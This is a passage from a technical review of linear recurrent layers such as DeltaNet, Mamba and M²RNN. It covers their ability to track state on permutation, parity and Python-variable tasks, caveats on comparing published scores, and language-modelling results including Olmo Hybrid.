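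| Recurrent, one layer | A sentence | Standard | 100.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Seven separate layers | One token | None | 100.0 | 28.1 | 0.0 |

All four models score perfectly at the training lengths, but at 11 to 19 swaps their scores range from 0.3% to 90.6%. Reusing the same layer helps only if the rest of the design does not make the computation depend on positions seen in training. With the standard encoding, the fifteenth swap has a position that did not occur in training. An encoding that repeats every two swaps restored most of the lost accuracy, reaching 87.1% at 11 to 19 swaps. Fujii and Yamakita suspect that Mamba-3 has a similar dependence on position.

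A wider recurrent block with four layers raised accuracy at 20 to 40 swaps to 35.1%, while a model with 12 separate layers of the same width stayed at 0%. Beyond 40 swaps, every model's accuracy was close to chance. Applying the block 25% more times than there were swaps raised one model's accuracy at 20 to 40 swaps from 20.0% to 29.4%, but further repetition reduced it. These models do not seem to process one swap per repetition, which a recurrence over tokens has to do.

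*PAR* (2026) uses labels to enforce this correspondence. For a task with d operations, the target at repetition k is the state after the first k operations, and the final state once k exceeds d. If the target is the final answer at every repetition, the model has to give that answer in early repetitions, before it can have computed it, which rewards shortcuts that fail on longer tasks. With the matching labels, a model trained on up to 16 operations in S_5 stayed nearly perfect up to 256, while accuracy collapsed with earlier ways of supervising such models.

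### Why published scores are hard to compare

The labels can change how hard a task is to learn. Chung and colleagues' group tasks require the running product after every token, while Delétang and colleagues' parity and cycle navigation tasks require one answer for the whole string. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiment, the dense recurrence needed 10 examples when every token had a label and 1,000 when only the final answer did. A model's failure with final-answer labels is therefore weak evidence that it would fail with a label at every token.

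Many experiments also use a curriculum that raises the maximum training length in stages, so that the model can learn single steps before it has to combine many of them. The final maximum length affects how far the test extrapolates beyond training. The longest test sequences were 1.6 times as long as the longest training sequences in Lahoti and colleagues' experiments, almost 17 times as long in Chung and colleagues', and 6.4 times as long in Grazzi and colleagues', which used no curriculum.

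Best-run scores also depend on the number of runs. If a model finds a reusable solution in 10% of independent runs, the chance that at least one run succeeds is 27% with three runs, 79% with 15, and nearly 100% with 81. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that their best scores do not show how reliably a model reaches them. The minimal sample sizes have the same weakness, because a sample size counts as sufficient if just one of 15 runs succeeds.

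Averages also hide variation between runs. In Jung and colleagues' study, the three runs of one six-layer recurrent model scored 29.4%, 17.8% and 10.8% at 20 to 40 swaps. A table of best runs would show 29.4%, and a table of means 19.3%. The choice of accuracy measure can make an even larger difference. Their one-layer recurrent model got the whole arrangement right in only 4.6% of these sequences, but got 36.1% of the individual colours right.

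## Code and language models trained with the changed transitions

Most of the experiments so far trained a small model on one artificial task. A language model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, and probably only a few of those predictions depend on following a sequence of updates. A change that lets a model solve parity may therefore do little for a language model and could even make it worse.

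### A hundred billion tokens of web text

Grazzi and colleagues trained language models with the original eigenvalue range [0, 1] and with the wider range [−1, 1], each on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb. They chose this collection of web pages because it contains more code than its filtered version. They expected the wider range to help mainly with code and mathematics, and to help DeltaNet more than Mamba.

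All the models trained stably without a change in the learning rate. The table gives their perplexity on Wikipedia text and their average accuracy on six tests of word prediction, common sense and school science. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Model | Perplexity, [0, 1] | Perplexity, [−1, 1] | Accuracy (%), [0, 1] | Accuracy (%), [−1, 1] |
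|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet, 340 million parameters | 24.68 | 24.54 | 46.1 | 45.8 |
| Mamba, 370 million | 24.84 | 25.02 | 47.3 | 48.2 |
| DeltaNet, 1.3 billion | 18.54 | 18.57 | 53.1 | 52.4 |

The differences are small and go in both directions. But at both sizes, the wider range lowered DeltaNet's perplexity on code and competition mathematics. It slightly raised perplexity on TriviaQA, whose questions mostly test memorised facts. Grazzi and colleagues had predicted this pattern.

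Mamba's perplexity got worse on the same test sets, including code and mathematics. Even with the wider eigenvalue range, Mamba cannot follow swaps among three or more variables. This may explain why it did not improve on code, but it does not explain why it got worse. DeltaNet's improvement is only indirect evidence of state tracking, because perplexity averages over all tokens and does not show whether the model improved where the next token depends on a tracked state.

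### Following variables through a Python session

*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the permutation task as a transcript of an interactive Python session, in which the right prediction depends on the state. Suppose a, b and c hold 1, 2 and 3. The command "a, b = b, a" swaps the first two values, and "b, c = c, b" then swaps the last two. If the next command is "print(b)", the model has to predict 3.

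The model gets only the printed values, as it would in real text, instead of a label after every token. Each print statement reveals only part of the state, because a full listing would let the model ignore all the earlier commands.

They first fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a Transformer, on sessions of 64 commands with five variables. When the commands were swaps, accuracy fell quickly as print statements became rarer. When each command could rearrange all five variables, the Transformer did not learn the task.

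They then trained three models with 280 million parameters from scratch on the harder version. The training sessions had up to 64 commands, with up to eight between print statements. DeltaNet with the range [−1, 1] learned the task with all five random seeds and still worked on sessions of 128 commands with a print statement every 16. Neither the Transformer nor DeltaNet with the range [0, 1] learned to do this reliably.

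DeltaNet's success is surprising at first, because every model in Grazzi and colleagues' earlier experiment failed on the full group S_5. The format may explain part of the difference, since a Python command takes several tokens and DeltaNet can apply a reflection at each one. The models were probably also much larger than the earlier ones.

To see how the trained model tracks the variables, Siems and colleagues examined its heads, the parts of a layer that each keep a separate state. In one head of layer 12, the eigenvalue in the direction of the key was close to −1 for most tokens, as a swap requires. They then gradually restricted the eigenvalues of one head at a time to [0, 1]. Restricting the layer 12 head made predictions of the variables much worse, while restricting any other head had no effect. This is strong evidence that the model relies on negative eigenvalues to track the variables.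 However, the sessions are synthetic and leave out most of what real programs contain, such as control flow and memory management.

### When the program hides part of its state

In these sessions, the model's input includes every swap. Real code may branch on a random number, a file or a server's reply, none of which is in the input. The model then has to keep a probability for each possible state.

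Suppose a list holds a and b, and the program swaps them with probability one half. The probabilities of the orders ab and ba become (0.5, 0.5). If a print statement then shows that a is first, the order ba is impossible, which leaves (0.5, 0). Dividing by the remaining total, 0.5, gives the correct probabilities (1, 0). This division, called renormalisation, is not linear because the divisor depends on the old probabilities. If they had been (0.9, 0.1), the divisor would have been 0.9.

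With only two states, a linear update can avoid the division. The print statement leaves only one possible order, which must have probability 1, so the update can erase the old state and write (1, 0). This doesn't work when more than one possibility remains.

The next example has the same structure as one by Siems and colleagues. A hidden variable x is 0 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2. At each step the program crashes with probability 0.5, and a log line sometimes shows that it is still running. The table gives the probabilities of "running with x = 0", "running with x = 1" and "crashed".

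| | Correct probabilities | Linear update without division |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | (0.8, 0.2, 0) |
| Step | (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) |
| Log line | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | (0.4, 0.1, 0) |
| Step | (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.05, 0.25) |
| Log line | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | (0.2, 0.05, 0) |

Writing a fixed vector at each log line would lose the four-to-one odds between the two values of x. Doubling the state at each log line would work in this table. However, a second log line directly after the first should change nothing, and the layer applies the same matrix to both. A lower layer could tell the two lines apart, but in general the right factor depends on the probabilities.

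The decoder can do the division instead, because the right-hand column keeps the correct odds. This is enough in exact arithmetic, but the stored numbers halve every cycle and reach zero within 150 cycles in 32-bit floating point.

A model can also store the probability that each position in a list holds each element. For ten elements this takes a table of 100 numbers, compared with 3,628,800 numbers for all possible orders. A print statement can then write a 1 into the table, which restores a probability that earlier steps had shrunk. This works if the program prints every variable from time to time. If it keeps printing the same one, the stored probabilities for the others can still shrink to zero.

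Siems and colleagues regard these cases as strong evidence that linear recurrences have trouble with uncertain states, but do not prove that every way of storing the probabilities fails. In finite precision, a linear recurrence could in principle give each possible table of probabilities its own state, though ten elements and ten levels of probability would require about 10^81 states.

### Olmo Hybrid and the factor of 2

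Olmo Hybrid is a language model with 7 billion parameters, trained on about 6 trillion tokens. It combines recurrent layers with attention, the Transformer's method of looking back at earlier tokens. Each attention layer follows three Gated DeltaNet layers, which include the factor of 2 that allows negative eigenvalues.

Hybrid models combine recurrent and attention layers because the two fail at different tasks. A recurrent layer has a fixed-size state, so it cannot store an arbitrarily long list, whereas attention can look up any item. *Olmo Hybrid* reports experiments that test this with small models on short pieces of code. In the state-tracking task, the model follows reassignments among five variables. In the recall task, it looks up one bit in a long list. A third task combines the two. The variables hold positions in the list, the program reassigns them, and the model has to give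 the bit at one of the resulting positions. The table gives accuracy in per cent with 128 updates, 128 bits, or both.

| Model | State tracking | Recall | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet, negative eigenvalues allowed | Near-perfect | 67.6 | Poor |
| Gated DeltaNet, positive only | 22.3 | 67.2 | Poor |
| Hybrid, negative eigenvalues allowed | Near-perfect | 100 | Near-perfect |
| Hybrid, positive only | 36.3 | 100 | 57.0 |

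Guessing gives 20% on the first task and 50% on the other two. Without negative eigenvalues, state tracking gets much worse in both architectures, while recall barely changes. The two versions of each model differ only in their eigenvalue range, so the sign of the eigenvalues causes the difference.

The effect disappears in ordinary language modelling. A second set of experiments trained models of up to a billion parameters on the same text and measured how many bits they used to encode each byte of test material, where fewer is better. The test material covered mathematics, code and question answering.

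| Model | 370 million | 600 million | 760 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.839 | 0.781 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Hybrid with Mamba-2 | 0.828 | 0.772 | 0.732 | 0.698 |
| Gated DeltaNet, negative eigenvalues allowed | 0.795 | 0.761 | 0.722 | 0.677 |
| Gated DeltaNet, positive only | 0.798 | 0.751 | 0.720 | 0.674 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, negative eigenvalues allowed | 0.799 | 0.754 | 0.717 | 0.669 |
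| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, positive only | 0.828 | 0.757 | 0.714 | 0.667 |

At a billion parameters, the hybrid with only positive eigenvalues is slightly better than the one that allows negative ones, and both beat the Transformer by a wider margin. Gated DeltaNet without attention is better with the positive range at six of the seven sizes tested. Allowing negative eigenvalues does not seem to explain why these models are better than the Transformer at language.

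The same caution applies to the full-sized model. Olmo Hybrid reached the score of Olmo 3, a very similar Transformer, on a broad knowledge test after 49% fewer training tokens. But Olmo Hybrid also has recurrent layers in place of three quarters of the attention layers, and there was no 7-billion-parameter version with only positive eigenvalues to compare it with. After the second stage of training, the gain on code was only 0.8 points, the smallest of the five areas tested, while the two groups of multiple-choice questions gained more than 3 points each. We might expect code to gain the most if state tracking were behind the improvement, but the code tests mostly ask for new programs, so they may not measure how well a model follows existing ones.

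*Olmo Hybrid* also gives a theoretical reason to expect wider benefits. If language modelling consists of many separate tasks, an architecture that can express more of them should learn them from fewer examples and reach a lower loss on the same data. The paper acknowledges that the experiments on eigenvalue sign may contradict this account, since the less expressive version learned language just as well. Possible explanations include more stable training and some other ability that Gated DeltaNet has even with positive eigenvalues.

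The finished model's scores dropped sharply when it was run with a standard software optimisation that slightly changes the rounding. Storing the recurrent state in 32-bit precision largely restored them. The developers suspect that small errors build up over repeated updates, much as they do in the affine models described in the section on error correction.

### One nonlinear layer among many linear ones

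In the layer that *M²RNN* introduces, the state is a matrix, as in DeltaNet, but the update applies a tanh to it:

Z_t = tanh(H_(t-1) W + k_t v_t^T),
H_t = f_t H_(t-1) + (1 − f_t) Z_t.

The matrix W is the same for every token. The gate f_t depends only on the token, so the program can compute all the gates in advance.

After training on sequences of 128 permutations from S_3, both this layer and a GRU stayed at least 99.5% accurate up to length 512. Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues did not learn the task. Gated DeltaProduct with two reflections was almost perfect up to length 256 and then lost accuracy. These results are consistent with the evidence that nonlinear updates can correct accumulated errors.

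The models in the language experiments have 7 billion parameters, of which about 1.1 billion are active for any one token, and were trained on 100 billion tokens. The hybrids have one attention layer for every seven recurrent layers. LongBench is a set of long-document tasks, including summarization, question answering and code.

| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy (%) | LongBench score |
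|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 14.94 | 61.76 | 11.2 |
| Hybrid with Mamba-2 | 13.10 | 65.03 | 18.8 |
| The same with one M²RNN layer | 13.01 | 65.33 | 13.1 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet | 13.51 | 64.64 | 23.1 |
| The same with one M²RNN layer | 13.07 | 65.80 | 30.4 |
| Hybrid with M²RNN | 13.00 | 65.56 | 24.6 |

*M²RNN* attributes the gains in the hybrids to the nonlinear update. State size cannot explain the advantage over Gated DeltaNet, whose state is three times as large. But Mamba-2, which cannot track parity, also has lower perplexity than Gated DeltaNet, and its hybrid's perplexity is only 0.10 higher than the nonlinear hybrid's. Perplexity in these models therefore does not follow their ability to track states. The language experiments also do not compare nonlinear updates with negative eigenvalues, because Gated DeltaNet apparently kept its default positive eigenvalue range.

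The individual tasks show a similar pattern. Replacing one Gated DeltaNet layer with an M²RNN layer raised LongBench scores most on TriviaQA, from 35.1 to 64.9. Grazzi and colleagues had used TriviaQA questions as an example of text that does not require state tracking. The score on one of the two code tasks rose from 9.7 to 20.1, while the score on the other fell from 16.3 to 15.1. BabiLong, a benchmark that hides short stories in long texts, includes a counting task that seems to require state tracking. Gated DeltaNet scored 95.4% on it, while a model made only of M²RNN layers scored 48.8%, the same as the Transformer.

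The published ablations vary the gate and the size of the state, and both have large effects. In a smaller model, adding a matrix state and a gate together lowered perplexity from 33.45 to 22.97. All four versions in that comparison are nonlinear, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the nonlinearity. A direct test would remove the tanh and keep everything else the same.

M²RNN layers cannot use a parallel scan, so a model made entirely of them trains more slowly than one made of linear layers. Replacing a single layer of the Gated DeltaNet hybrid with an M²RNN layer lowered training speed by at most 6%. The slowdown can be larger for very long inputs. With 128,000 tokens split across eight processors, adding one M²RNN layer to the Mamba-2 hybrid made training about 26% slower, although the model still trained 2.6 times as fast as the Transformer. The test was deliberately unfavourable, because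 it gave the processors no other work while they waited for the nonlinear layer. The parallel solvers described earlier might reduce the slowdown, but their memory use grows with the size of the state.

### What released models use

As of April 2026, most released language models with recurrent layers still had only positive eigenvalues. The table combines the descriptions in *Olmo Hybrid* with the update rules of the layers.

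| Model | Recurrent layer | Negative or complex eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo Hybrid | Gated DeltaNet | Negative |
| Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 | Gated DeltaNet | Neither |
| Kimi Linear | Kimi Delta Attention | Neither |
| Nemotron-H, Nemotron 3 Nano, Falcon H1 | Mamba-2 | Neither |
| Falcon Mamba | Mamba | Neither |
| RecurrentGemma | Griffin | Neither |
| xLSTM 7B | mLSTM | Neither |

Some newer architectures have the wider eigenvalue range built in. Mamba-3 has complex eigenvalues because it rotates its state, and Siems and colleagues count RWKV-7 among the models that allow negative eigenvalues.

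The programs for Mamba-2 and the mLSTM multiply long runs of transitions by adding logarithms, which improves numerical accuracy but works only for positive numbers. Grazzi and colleagues note that their change is not directly compatible with this method. Gated DeltaNet has no such obstacle, but its developers may have seen no benefit on ordinary language benchmarks. The *Olmo Hybrid* experiments also found no benefit on such benchmarks, but the model kept the factor because results with it were slightly more consistent across model sizes.
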